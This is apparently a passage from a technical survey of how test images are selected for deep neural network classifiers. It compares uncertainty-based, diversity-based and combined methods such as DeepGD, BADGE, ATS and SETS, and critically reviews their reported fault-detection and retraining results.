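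### Estimating faults by clustering

Varied images should reveal varied mistakes, but testing this requires a way to count faults. Nobody can point to the faulty part of a neural network as they can to a faulty line of code, so *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* estimates the number of faults by grouping similar mispredictions.

They first collect every image that the classifier gets wrong, in both the training set and the test set. They represent each image by 512 VGG-16 features and two more for its true and predicted classes. UMAP compresses these 514 numbers into fewer, in a way meant to keep similar images close together. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, then finds dense groups and discards isolated images as noise. They tried more than 500 settings for each dataset and network and kept the ones that gave the tightest, best separated clusters. A LeNet-5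 network for MNIST misclassified 8,055 training images and 1,215 test images, which formed 85 clusters. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the number of clusters ranged from 85 to 187.

To check that the images in a cluster were misclassified for a common reason, the group retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on the original training set plus 85 percent of one cluster, repeating this for each of the ten largest clusters. The original networks were wrong on every image in these clusters. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67 and 69 percent of the held-out images from the same cluster, and 28 and 30 percent of the images in the other clusters. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar gap on MNIST, using a different feature extractor, ResNet-50, to form the clusters. The gap supports treating clusters as separate faults, but the gains on other clusters show that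 these faults overlap considerably. The smaller clusters had too few images for this test.

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses a simpler count, in which each pair of true class and wrongly predicted class is one type of fault. A 7 classified as a 1 is one type, and ten classes give 90 types. The count needs no extractor and no tuning, but it treats a crossed 7 and a smudged 7 as the same fault if the classifier classifies both as 2.

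### Do varied sets contain more faults?

For each of six combinations of network and dataset, the group drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. They computed the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between a set's diversity and the number of fault clusters represented in it. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in all 30 cases for geometric diversity. It was significant in 10 cases for the standard-deviation measure and in only 5 for the best of seven coverage measures.

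The correlations are consistent but weak, between 0.25 and 0.39 for two MNIST networks, one Fashion-MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. Squaring a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.09, so diversity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ranking. The group expected moderate values because clusters only approximate faults. More varied sets tended to contain slightly more kinds of mistake, but in preliminary experiments the group found no significant correlation between diversity and the number of mispredictions.

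The comparison may be circular, because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters. A set that is spread out in VGG-16's feature space might cover more clusters of any kind, whether or not they represent faults. To check this, the group clustered the whole test set, including the correctly classified images, and counted how many clusters each set covered. This count had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults in any of eight cases. That is reassuring, but using a different feature extractor for the faults would have been a stronger check.

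Zhang and colleagues come closer to such a check, since they use ResNet-50 to cluster the images. They also had each method choose the sets, whereas the correlation study compared only random ones. The table averages their results over seven MNIST settings and four budgets, which average 125 chosen images.

| Method | Mispredictions chosen | Fault clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.1 | 3.0 |
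| Geometric diversity | 14.1 | 2.9 |
| Standard deviation | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| Gini score | 70.4 | 12.0 |

Choosing images for diversity was no better than choosing at random, either at finding mistakes or at finding different kinds of mistake. Choosing by Gini score ignores variety, but it found four times as many fault clusters because it found five times as many mispredictions. The cluster count may undervalue varied sets if the clusters were formed from the chosen images alone, because the clustering method discards isolated images as noise.

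Classifier accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The MNIST networks in the correlation study were 85 to 88 percent accurate, so 100 random digits contained 12 to 16 mistakes, which could be of many kinds or few. Zhang and colleagues' LeNet-5 made only about one mistake per 100 ordinary digits. When half the pool was adversarial and mistakes were common, the sets chosen by standard deviation covered 13.8 clusters, compared with 11.8 for those chosen by geometric diversity and 11.3 for random sets.

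### Varied images that the classifier already knows

A diversity measure does not use the classifier, so a poorly trained classifier's unreliable outputs cannot affect it. Selecting for diversity can also find images that the classifier confidently mislabels. If the extractor places crossed sevens in a region of their own, a varied set will probably include one or two of them, even if the classifier is sure they are 2s.

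When the classifier is accurate, selecting by diversity alone uses most of the labelling budget on images that the classifier already gets right, often so confidently that their labels hardly change the weights. Ash and colleagues make this objection, as do Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*. It is the main reason for combining diversity with uncertainty, as DeepGD does.

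Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that varied sets behave much like random samples. When they used the chosen images to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the whole pool, the average error over 22 classification settings was 2.2 points for both diversity measures and 2.0 for random selection. Over the same settings, the average error was about 36 points for the Gini score, which is designed to pick difficult images.

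### The choice of extractor

Every score in this section except compression distance on raw pixels depends on the extractor. If the extractor places a crossed 7 next to an ordinary 2, no formula applied afterwards can separate them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose VGG-16 for DeepGD because earlier work had found it comparable to more complex networks such as ResNet50 and VGG19. VGG-16 is a reasonable starting point, but it learned its features from photographs, and those features may not suit digits or medical scans.

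In active learning, the quality of the features can strongly affect how well a diversity method works. Sener and Savarese found that their method had a much larger lead when the network also learned from unlabelled images, and they credit the better features that resulted. Ash and colleagues found that, with a simple network that has no convolutional layers, the k-centre method often did worse than random selection on more complex data because distances between the network's features meant little. Both experiments used the classifier's own features, so they don't show which separate extractor to use.

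The number of "faults" found in a test set also depends partly on the extractor. Zhang and colleagues tried three language models as extractors for clustering misclassified film reviews. They scored the clusters from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter and better separated groups. RoBERTa scored 0.91, ELECTRA 0.43 and BERT 0.16. The three models have similar designs, yet the reviews formed clear groups with RoBERTa and almost none with BERT.

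CLIP and SigLIP, newer pretrained networks that learn from images paired with text, place images and phrases in a common space, so a program can find the phrases that best fit an image. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use these phrases in a measure called concept-based diversity, which scores a set of images by how varied its phrases are. On three classifiers, with sets of 1 to 10 percent of the test images, the measure correlated strongly with geometric diversity with either network, and it was about 2.5 to 35 times faster to compute. This speed is useful because a search may score thousands of candidate sets.

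The agreement suggests that the older measure does not depend on quirks of one network. However, the comparison used geometric diversity as the reference, so it cannot show whether CLIP's features are better at finding faults. The published version is also not black-box, because it translates the classifier's inner representation into CLIP's space to avoid running CLIP on every image. A tester without access to the classifier's internals could run CLIP on the images directly, but would lose some of the speed.

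## Choosing images that are both uncertain and varied

Ranking images by uncertainty can fill the labelling budget with near-duplicates, and selecting for variety uses much of it on images the classifier already gets right. Researchers have combined the two approaches to avoid both problems, with methods ranging from a filter that takes seconds to a search through about 200,000 candidate sets.

### Filtering by uncertainty first

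The simplest combination has two stages. It takes the predicted probabilities, a feature vector for each image and the label budget, and it returns a set of images to label:

1. Score every image in the pool for uncertainty and keep the highest-scoring ones, for example 600 for a budget of 200.
2. Cluster the feature vectors of those 600 into 200 groups.
3. Pick the most uncertain image in each group.

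If 180 of the 600 are near-identical pictures of one snowy road sign, they should end up in one group or a few, so the labellers see only a handful. The size of the filter sets the balance between uncertainty and variety. If it keeps only 200 images, the clustering has nothing to remove, and if it keeps the whole pool, many of the groups will contain only images the classifier already classifies well. A small filter also excludes confident mistakes, such as the crossed seven with a Gini score of 0.039.

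Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe SETS, a published method of this kind that they use as a baseline. It also keeps three times as many images as the budget allows, but it replaces the clustering with a step that takes less computation. It sorts the 600 images by uncertainty, splits them into 200 groups of three, and takes from each group the image with the best mix of uncertainty and added diversity. This requires about 600 diversity calculations, whereas a greedy method that compared all the remaining candidates at every step would need about 100,000.

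The shortcut makes SETS worse at avoiding repeats. The 180 pictures of the sign have almost equal scores, so if each group consists of neighbours in the ranking, as the description suggests, they would fill about 60 groups. SETS would then have to pick one picture of the sign from each of those groups. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, and add that the filter may discard useful images.

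*BAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reverses the two stages for active learning. It trains a network to predict the angle by which each unlabelled image has been rotated, clusters the network's features, and sorts the images by how close they lie to the border between two clusters. In each round, the method takes the next stretch of this ordering, called a sub-pool, and selects the images in it with the lowest top probability. With 50 labels per round, the method would select every image in a sub-pool of 50 regardless of uncertainty, while a sub-pool of all 10,000 images would make it plain uncertainty sampling.

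BAL chooses the size by trying several, labelling a batch and training a network for each. Ash and colleagues warn against this kind of tuning in active learning because each setting selects different images and so uses up labels. BAL beat the best earlier method by 1.2 percent on the usual benchmarks. When only 4 percent of the images had labels, it beat that method by 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and 26 percent on SVHN.

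Zhang and colleagues describe DAT, a method that splits the pool differently to handle distribution shift. It ranks the images that resemble the training data by Gini score and picks at random from the rest, so that it doesn't rely on the classifier's outputs for images unlike any it has learned from. Separating the two kinds of image normally requires the training data, so DAT is not black-box.

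### Spreading the budget over pairs of classes

Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritisation (MCP) needs only the predicted probabilities and the budget, with no feature extractor. It assigns each uncertain image to the boundary between its two most probable classes, then selects evenly from all the boundaries. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for classes 7, 2 and 1 belongs to the boundary between 7 and 2. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so a budget of 200 allows four or five images per pair, and 180 pictures of one sign could take up only a few of the labels.

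Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) designed MCP for retraining in *Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization to Promote Neural Network Retraining*, reasoning that the classifier needs enough useful examples near each boundary to redraw it. One drawback is that MCP gives every boundary the same number of labels, even though a digit classifier may confuse 4 with 9 often and 0 with 1 almost never. MCP also treats all images on the same boundary as alike, so it cannot distinguish crossed sevens from smudged ones.

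Shen and colleagues tested MCP with three models in 33 simulated settings and judged it by the quality of the retrained models. They report that MCP gave significantly better results than the competing methods and ran faster. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues consider MCP outdated because later methods outperform it. They cite the DeepGD paper, among others, but its experiments did not include MCP.

### Adding images with new output patterns

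Adaptive test selection (ATS) also works from the predicted probabilities, but it builds the set one image at a time. At each step it compares the output vector of every remaining image with those of the images already chosen, and adds one whose output covers a new pattern, favouring uncertain images. If the set already contains an image with the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), another with the same output adds no new pattern, but one with (0.01, 0.50, 0.49) does. Selecting 200 images from 10,000 takes about two million comparisons, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left ATS out of their experiments partly because it needs so much computation.

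A classifier's outputs are an imperfect measure of how varied the images are. A crossed seven and a smudged seven count as repeats if the classifier gives them the same probabilities, while two pictures of the same sign can count as different if their outputs differ. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* adds that diversity measured on outputs is unreliable when the classifier is inaccurate.

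*Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022), which introduced ATS, reports that ATS beat all the other selection methods tested, both at finding faults and at improving the classifier. An independent comparison in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) is less favourable. The table gives the fault detection rates, in percent, for selecting 5 and 10 percent of the images.

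| Classifier | Budget | Random | Gini | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 5% | 21.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 10% | 21.3 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 5% | 18.8 | 58.2 | 60.2 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 10% | 18.8 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| LeNet-1, Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 31.2 | 57.8 | 53.3 |
| LeNet-1, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 31.0 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Both methods are far better than random selection, and each beats the other in three of the six cases. A method that looks for new patterns could still find more kinds of mistake without finding more mistakes, but these rates do not measure how many kinds a method finds.

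### DeepGD, a search over whole sets

DeepGD rates each candidate set by the average Gini score of its images and by its geometric diversity, and searches for sets that are high on both. Its inputs are the predicted probabilities, the VGG-16 feature vectors and the budget. The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It keeps a population of candidate sets, combines and alters them, and carries the better ones over to the next generation.

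Aghababaeyan and colleagues start with 700 random sets of the required size and run the following steps for 300 generations:

1. Combine pairs of sets (crossover), at a rate of 75 percent.
2. Replace a few images in the resulting sets (mutation), at a rate of 70 percent.
3. Compute both scores for the new sets and select the ones that survive.
4. Store the best sets found so far.

Crossover first sorts each parent set by Gini score. Suppose two sets of four images have the scores 0.62, 0.50, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.58, 0.44, 0.20, 0.10, which average 0.37 and 0.33. If the cut falls in the middle, one child gets the top halves (0.62, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.44) and averages about 0.54. The other child gets the bottom halves and averages about 0.17, so it will probably not survive. If a child contains the same image twice, the algorithm replaces the repeat with a random image.

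Mutation corrects for redundancy. It computes how much the set's geometric diversity would fall without each of the 2 percent of images with the lowest Gini scores, then replaces the half that contribute least with random images from the pool. In a set of 200, this means replacing two of the four least uncertain images. The group limited the diversity calculation to these few images because it takes a lot of computation. The mutation rate of 70 percent is far above the usual recommendations, but lower rates gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

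These steps can still select images that the classifier confidently mislabels. In a set of 200 images, replacing one that has a Gini score of 0.60 with a crossed seven that scores 0.04 lowers the average score by only 0.003. The crossed seven can therefore stay in the set if it adds enough diversity, although the sorting before crossover makes this less likely.

The search usually ends with many sets, because some are more uncertain and others more varied. One set dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The sets that no other set dominates form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. DeepGD returns the set on this curve closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value of each score. Here is an invented example with four sets, where diversity is the logarithm of the determinant.

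| Set | Average Gini score | Diversity | Distance to the ideal point | Distance after rescaling both scores to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | 102 | dominated by Y | dominated by Y |
| X | 0.60 | 100 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.55 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Z | 0.30 | 105 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The published formula uses the raw scores. The average Gini score cannot exceed 1, while diversity can vary by several units, so diversity has more effect on the result and the formula picks set Z, which has by far the lowest uncertainty. With rescaled scores, the formula picks Y, the obvious compromise. The paper does not mention rescaling at this step, though the group's code may include it.

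The algorithm scores roughly 210,000 of the $10^{424}$ possible sets of 200, so it depends heavily on well-designed crossover and mutation steps. With a budget of 100, replacing DeepGD's crossover with an ordinary one lowered the share of faults found from 39.6 to 31.0 percent on Fashion-MNIST and from 59.7 to 54.0 percent on CIFAR-10. Replacing its mutation with random mutation lowered the share to 32.5 and 49.0 percent, respectively.

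### The faults DeepGD finds

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DeepGD with other methods on six combinations of network and dataset, using budgets of 100, 300 and 500 images. They divided the number of fault clusters covered by the chosen images by the budget or the total number of clusters, whichever was smaller. If a dataset has 85 clusters and 100 chosen images cover 34 of them, the result is 40 percent. The table gives the average percentage over the six combinations.

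| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 20.7 | 30.8 |
| Gini | 42.3 | 53.7 | 67.8 |
| ATS | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 |
| Maximum probability | 44.2 | 55.8 | 70.2 |
| DeepGD | 47.3 | 58.2 | 72.0 |

DeepGD has the highest average at every budget, and its lead over each competitor is statistically significant across the 18 cases. But its lead over maximum probability is only 3.2 points at 100 labels and 1.8 at 500. For LeNet-5 on MNIST with 100 labels, its 5-point lead amounts to about four more faults. ATS finds no more kinds of fault than the Gini score does, although it selects for variety.

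The group recommends DeepGD mainly because it is the only method that is always at or near the top. The second-best method changes from case to case, so a tester who picks one of the others may end up with the worst. With 300 labels for LeNet-1, for example, DeepGD found 54 percent of the faults and the Gini score found 44 percent. However, maximum probability found 53 percent, and it was at most 5 points behind DeepGD in all 18 cases. A tester could therefore avoid most of the risk by always using maximum probability. DeepGD measures uncertainty with the Gini score, which did worse than maximum probability, so a version using maximum probability might have done slightly better.

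DeepGD's results also vary between runs because its search is random. For LeNet-5 on MNIST with 300 labels, ten runs found between 60 and 68 percent of the faults. Selecting by maximum probability found 63 percent, so a single DeepGD run can do worse than this simple score.

The fault count probably favours DeepGD a little, because the fault clusters and the diversity score both rely on VGG-16 features. The group also reports that DeepGD's sets had the highest geometric diversity in all 18 cases, but DeepGD is built to maximise that score.

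### Retraining on DeepGD's choices

For the retraining experiment, Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 chosen images to the original training set. They measured accuracy on the original test set and on a set five times as large, made by separately shearing, rotating, zooming, blurring and adjusting the brightness of every test image. The researchers who proposed ATS had already made these versions for three of the four datasets, and Aghababaeyan's group made them for SVHN. To find the possible gain, they retrained each network on all the original test images, and separately on all the transformed ones. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

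| Method | Gain on original images (points) | Share of possible gain | Gain on transformed images (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 4.3 | 52% | 7.1 | 30% |
| Maximum probability | 4.7 | 54% | 7.3 | 31% |
| ATS | 4.6 | 53% | 7.5 | 32% |
| DeepGD | 5.3 | 63% | 8.8 | 38% |

DeepGD had the largest gain in all six combinations. On transformed images, its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.07 points on Fashion-MNIST to 2.74 points for LeNet-5 on MNIST.

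The group left out random selection, so the experiment does not show how much any of the methods gains over it. They say they included only black-box methods because these had been much better than white-box ones at finding faults, and elsewhere they say they excluded random selection because its results were far inferior. But those results concern finding faults, and random selection does much better at retraining. In the replication by Weiss and Tonella, it achieved about two thirds of DeepGini's gain on shifted images.

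A second weakness is that the group deliberately undertrained some of the networks slightly, to leave room for improvement. They point out that the resulting accuracies match those in earlier studies of test selection. Still, their LeNet-1 classified only 84.5 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for the one Zhang and colleagues used. Training such a network further would probably improve it even without new images.

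The results for LeNet-1 suggest that most of the improvement came from the retraining itself rather than from the new images. Adding DeepGD's 300 images raised accuracy on the original test set by 11.10 points, and so did adding all 10,000. The other three methods gained 10.39 or 10.40. On SVHN, DeepGD's 300 images raised accuracy by 1.24 points and all 26,032 raised it by 1.25. If the new images were responsible for most of the improvement, adding many more should have increased it. A control that retrained the networks on the old images alone would have settled the question. This doubt applies mainly to the size of the gains and less to the comparison between methods, since all four started from the same networks and added the same number of images.

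A third problem is that the evaluation images include the retraining images or altered copies of them. The original test set of 10,000 contains all 300 images used for retraining, so memorised labels alone could add up to 3 points. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the transformed images are the better test, because none of them were used in retraining, and report the original test set as well to check that retraining did improve accuracy. But every transformed image is a version of an original one, so 1,500 of the 50,000 (3 percent) are altered copies of the retraining images, while DeepGD's average lead over the next-best method is 1.2 points. All four methods benefit from the copies, though not necessarily by the same amount.

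The group averaged five runs for DeepGD and ATS but does not mention repeated training for the Gini score and maximum probability. A lead of 2.74 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but a lead of 0.07 points could easily be.

### Combining the two aims through gradients

Ash and colleagues propose BADGE, an active learning method that represents each image by a single vector. The vector is long if the classifier is uncertain, and its direction depends on the image's features and on the classes the classifier rates as likely. BADGE therefore needs neither a separate diversity score nor a trade-off curve.

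The vector is a gradient, which here describes how training on the image would change the weights of the last layer. Computing it requires a label, so BADGE treats the predicted class $\hat{y}$ as correct. Let $z$ be the vector of activations that enters the last layer. The gradient has one block per class, and the block for class $i$ is

$$(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = \hat{y}])\, z$$

where the indicator is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The squared length of the whole vector is

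$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_{\hat{y}}\Big)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

The factor in brackets is 0.49 for the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and 0.0006 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). If a different class were correct, its probability would replace $p_{\hat{y}}$ in the formula. No class has a higher probability than the predicted one, so the true gradient is at least as long as the one that BADGE computes. Ash and colleagues therefore call the length of BADGE's gradient a conservative estimate of the image's influence on the classifier.

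The factor in brackets also equals $2(1 - p_{(1)})$ minus the Gini score, so it depends only on the predicted probabilities. For images A, B and C, which the four uncertainty scores ranked differently, it is 0.49, 0.375 and 0.24. It therefore ranks them in the same order as margin does.

BADGE then selects a batch with k-means++, a procedure for choosing the starting points of a clustering algorithm. It picks the first image at random, and each later one with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its vector and the nearest vector already chosen. Once it has picked one picture of the snowy sign, it has almost no chance of picking another, because their vectors are close together. It is also unlikely to pick more than one image that the classifier is sure about, because those images all have vectors near zero.

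The k-means++ procedure approximates sampling sets of images with probability proportional to their determinant, which is geometric diversity applied to gradients. In tests by Ash and colleagues, both methods gave almost identical accuracy, but k-means++ was much faster. With small batches, the determinant depends mainly on the lengths of the gradient vectors, and therefore on uncertainty, while variety matters more with large batches. BADGE therefore needs no setting to balance uncertainty and variety.

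Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with six other methods, including random selection, on seven datasets. They started with 100 random labels, added batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and trained a new network after each batch. They ran each experiment five times. BADGE did best overall. Margin did equally well with the two smaller batch sizes and with a simple network without convolutional layers, but it did worse with batches of 10,000. In the running example, which has a budget of 200, margin might therefore do as well as BADGE.

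BADGE needs $z$, the activations inside the classifier, so it is not black-box. Aghababaeyan and colleagues list this as one difference from DeepGD. They also object that active learning requires people to label images in every round of training, though that matters less if the developers run BADGE once, for a single batch. A tester could also replace $z$ with the VGG-16 features and keep the rest of the method, since the other factors come from the predicted probabilities. Ash and colleagues did not test this version.

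### Search time and newer methods

In the original experiments, DeepGD took between 200 and 850 seconds to choose up to 500 images, while the Gini score and maximum probability took about five seconds. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider the longer time acceptable because labelling costs far more than computing and testers rarely have to select images. This is reasonable for a budget of a few hundred labels.

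Running time becomes a serious obstacle for large pools and budgets. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran DeepGD on ImageNet, drawing candidates from 50,000 images. Even after they cut the search from 300 generations to 10, selecting the largest set took 233,744 seconds (about 2.7 days), compared with 70 seconds for Margin. They estimate that the full search would have taken more than 80 days.

Their own method (2026) combines margin with concept-based diversity, which describes each image by the ten phrases that fit it best. The diversity of a set is the entropy of its phrases:

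$$-\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of phrase $j$ among all the phrases in the set. The method ranks the pool by margin and immediately accepts the top images until they fill a tenth of the budget, or 20 out of 200. It then goes down the ranking and accepts an image only if it raises the entropy.

For example, a set with one picture of the snowy sign and one of a bus, with no phrases in common, has 20 equally frequent phrases and an entropy of 4.32. A second picture of the sign with the same ten phrases would lower the entropy to 4.24, so the method rejects it. Unlike SETS, the method has no fixed cut-off, so it can go as far down the ranking as necessary. Selecting the largest set from ImageNet took 154 seconds, after about 65 minutes of preparation, which a tester has to do only once per classifier. The preparation also requires the training set, which is another reason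 the published method is not black-box.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured retraining gains by splitting the test images into candidates and held-out images, which avoids the overlap in the DeepGD experiments. They fine-tuned each network on the chosen candidates and averaged five runs. The table gives each method's share of the possible gain, which is the improvement from fine-tuning on all the candidates. The shares are averaged over budgets of 3 to 20 percent (5 to 20 percent for ImageNet).

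| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| DeepGD | 57% | 33% | 22% (10 generations) |
| SETS | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| Concept-based diversity after a random start | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| Concept-based diversity after a start by margin | 79% | 52% | 38% |

DeepGD beat margin in 13 of the 17 combinations of dataset and budget, but by only 2 to 6 points on average. SETS was better than DeepGD on two of the three datasets, although it does fewer diversity calculations, and it was much faster. The new method had the largest gain in every case. It did much worse after a random start, which suggests that variety alone is not enough.

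The comparison also covered three methods that use more information about the classifier. DATIS compares images with the training set. RTS sorts the pool into noisy, suspicious and probably correct images, and selects the suspicious ones first. GTS (2026) predicts each image's label from its neighbours and favours images for which the classifier predicts a different label. The three methods' averages ranged from 40 to 63 percent on CIFAR-10, 21 to 31 percent on CIFAR-100 and 22 to 29 percent on ImageNet.

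These percentages may exaggerate the practical differences. The candidates were ordinary test images, similar to the networks' training images, and the possible gain from such images can be tiny. In the 2022 experiment by Hu and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 classifier gained only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy from 10,000 of them. If the possible gain were that small here, the 24-point gap between the new method and margin on CIFAR-10 would amount to less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, or about four images in a held-out set of 5,000.

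The results also fluctuate, which is consistent with the possible gain being small. On CIFAR-10, Margin achieved 73 percent of the possible gain with a budget of 5 percent, but only 47 percent with a budget of 20 percent. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute such drops to forgetting, and consider chance unlikely because they averaged five runs. Forgetting is plausible if they fine-tuned on the new images alone, as their description suggests. In that case, the ranking of the methods may not hold for retraining on old and new images together.

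They also chose the initial share of a tenth after trying several values on two of the three classifiers in the comparison, though anything from 5 to 15 percent worked about equally well. The comparison has no purely random baseline. The closest substitute, their method with a random start, did worse than margin on all three datasets, but the diversity step selects most of its images.

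## Comparisons of many methods under the same conditions

Researchers who propose a selection method usually choose the competing methods, networks and pools for its first test, and their method usually wins. ATS beat every competitor in the paper that introduced it but not in later tests by other researchers. Comparisons that run many methods under the same conditions give better evidence, especially when the researchers invented none of the methods. The broadest is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested 15 methods on finding mispredictions, estimating accuracy and retraining.

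### The design

Six of the 15 methods are black-box: random selection, the Gini score, entropy, geometric diversity, the standard-deviation measure and MCP. Most of the others need the network's activations or its training data. They include neuron coverage, surprise adequacy, DAT, and four methods designed to estimate accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues ran the methods in 30 settings, each a combination of a pool and a network. Seven settings use handwritten digits, seven Android apps, eight film reviews, and eight road pictures from which a network predicts a steering angle. Five of the 15 methods need class probabilities, so they cannot handle the steering task and run only in the other 22 settings. With budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, this makes 1,640 combinations of method, setting and budget.

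Thirteen settings have pools of ordinary data. In the other 17, half the pool is shifted, in one of five ways:

- corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy images
- adversarial inputs, for images an equal mixture of three attacks
- inputs from a different collection, such as the handwriting in EMNIST instead of MNIST
- apps from later years than the training data
- an unusual mixture of classes, such as a pool of digits in which 34 percent are zeros and only 2 percent are nines

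### Three aims, three rankings

The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings and the four budgets, which average 125 images. K-multisection coverage is a later variant of neuron coverage.

| Method | Mispredictions chosen | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Retraining gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise adequacy (distance-based) | 105.1 | 73.1 | −0.28 |
| Gini | 59.1 | 35.9 | 3.59 |
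| Entropy | 58.6 | 35.5 | 3.69 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.2 | 4.31 |
| Random | 15.6 | 2.0 | about 4.2 |
| Standard deviation | 15.6 | 2.2 | about 2.5 |
| k-multisection coverage | 13.5 | 6.7 | 4.37 |

Surprise adequacy finds the most mistakes but has the lowest gain. The Gini score and entropy find almost four times as many mistakes as random selection, but their gain is about half a point lower. The published averages understate this gap because random selection's 4.04 points covers all 30 settings, including the steering ones, while the Gini score's 3.59 covers only the 22 classification settings. On those 22, random selection gained roughly 4.2 points and beat the Gini score in at least 16.

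The average gains depend heavily on a few settings. The pool with adversarial digits alone accounts for about two fifths of random selection's total gain and more than a third of its lead over the Gini score. K-multisection coverage has the highest average, but it was in the top group in only two of the 22 settings when a statistical test sorted the methods into groups with clearly different results. PACE, which clusters the images and picks representatives from each cluster, averaged 4.15 points and was in the top group in eight settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend PACE for retraining, partly because coverage is slow. Choosing 200 images in each of the seven digit settings took 2,561 seconds in total with k-multisection coverage, 19 with PACE and 25 with the Gini score.

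The poor average for surprise adequacy comes entirely from the seven malware settings, where retraining on its choices lowered accuracy by as much as 28 points. Without them it gained about 3.6 points, so retraining on mistakes did not generally damage the classifier. That gain is still smaller than the 4.4 points for the Gini score and about 5.1 for random selection.

MCP and DAT, both built for retraining, gained 2.85 and 4.01 points, less than random selection did. None of the four methods built for estimating accuracy estimated it as well as random selection did. One of them, which uses surprise adequacy to guide its sampling, was off by 22.7 points on average, probably because it picks too many mispredicted images.

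Surprise adequacy's ability to find mistakes is also less certain than this ranking suggests. In the replication by Weiss and Tonella, it was clearly worse than the softmax scores on every image dataset. Li and colleagues converted surprise scores into a form of coverage before ranking the images, and the resulting order was about as good as random on most of their image pools. Zhang and colleagues ranked images directly by surprise and looked only at the top 200 or fewer, whereas the other two comparisons used APFD, which depends on the order of the whole pool. These differences may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

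The counts of fault clusters are less trustworthy than the counts of mispredictions. For one malware network, the published table lists 4.25 clusters among 0.25 mispredictions for random selection, which is impossible. For each of the 15 methods, the cluster counts are identical on two different sets of film reviews.

### The results on images

For image classification, this comparison used only MNIST and three small networks (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) with about 7,000 to 90,000 parameters. The table shows the retraining gain, in percentage points, for four of the seven settings.

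| Pool and network | Random | Gini | Entropy | Geometric diversity | Standard deviation | Surprise adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, LeNet-1 | 3.94 | 3.41 | 3.46 | 4.10 | 4.12 | 3.71 |
| Ordinary digits, LeNet-4 | 2.60 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 2.52 | 2.80 | 1.99 |
| Unusual mixture of classes, LeNet-5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Half from EMNIST, LeNet-5 | 5.97 | 5.34 | 5.30 | 5.83 | 6.18 | 5.04 |

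In every row, random selection and the two diversity measures gained more than the two uncertainty scores, usually by about half a point. Results were similar in the other three settings, all with LeNet-5, except on corrupted digits, where entropy gained 3.20 points, more than geometric diversity (2.99), standard deviation (2.83) or the Gini score (2.59). On ordinary digits, the Gini score again gained about half a point less than random selection. On adversarial digits, random selection gained 38.3 points, entropy 36.0 and the Gini score about 33.2.

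For LeNet-1 on ordinary digits, the five methods that found the most mistakes had the five lowest gains, but much of this apparent disadvantage comes from the bias of testing on the leftover pool. On the EMNIST pool, surprise adequacy chose 120 mispredicted images and random selection about ten, and their gains were 5.04 and 5.97 points. Both corrected about 82 percent of the mistakes that remained. All six methods in the table corrected between 80 and 86 percent on this pool, so the differences are small by this measure.

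The digit results therefore give no reason to prefer an uncertainty score to random selection, and only weak evidence against using one. The differences between the diversity measures and random selection are even smaller, at most about 0.2 points in the table, or about 20 digits.

### Kinds of shift

The gain in accuracy depends mainly on how many mistakes the classifier makes on the pool. LeNet-5 correctly classified 98.7 percent of the ordinary digits, 92.8 percent of the pool with EMNIST images and 50.1 percent of the adversarial pool. Retraining on randomly selected images raised its accuracy by 0.96, 5.97 and 38.3 points, respectively. In each case, retraining corrected between 72 and 83 percent of the mistakes that remained in the pool.

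Retraining helps little, and can lower accuracy, when the classifier already fits the data. Accuracy fell for one of the steering networks and for two of the four film-review networks on ordinary data, both when Zhang and colleagues chose the new data at random and when they used most of the other methods. They attribute the small gains to a lack of new information in data that the network has already learned to handle.

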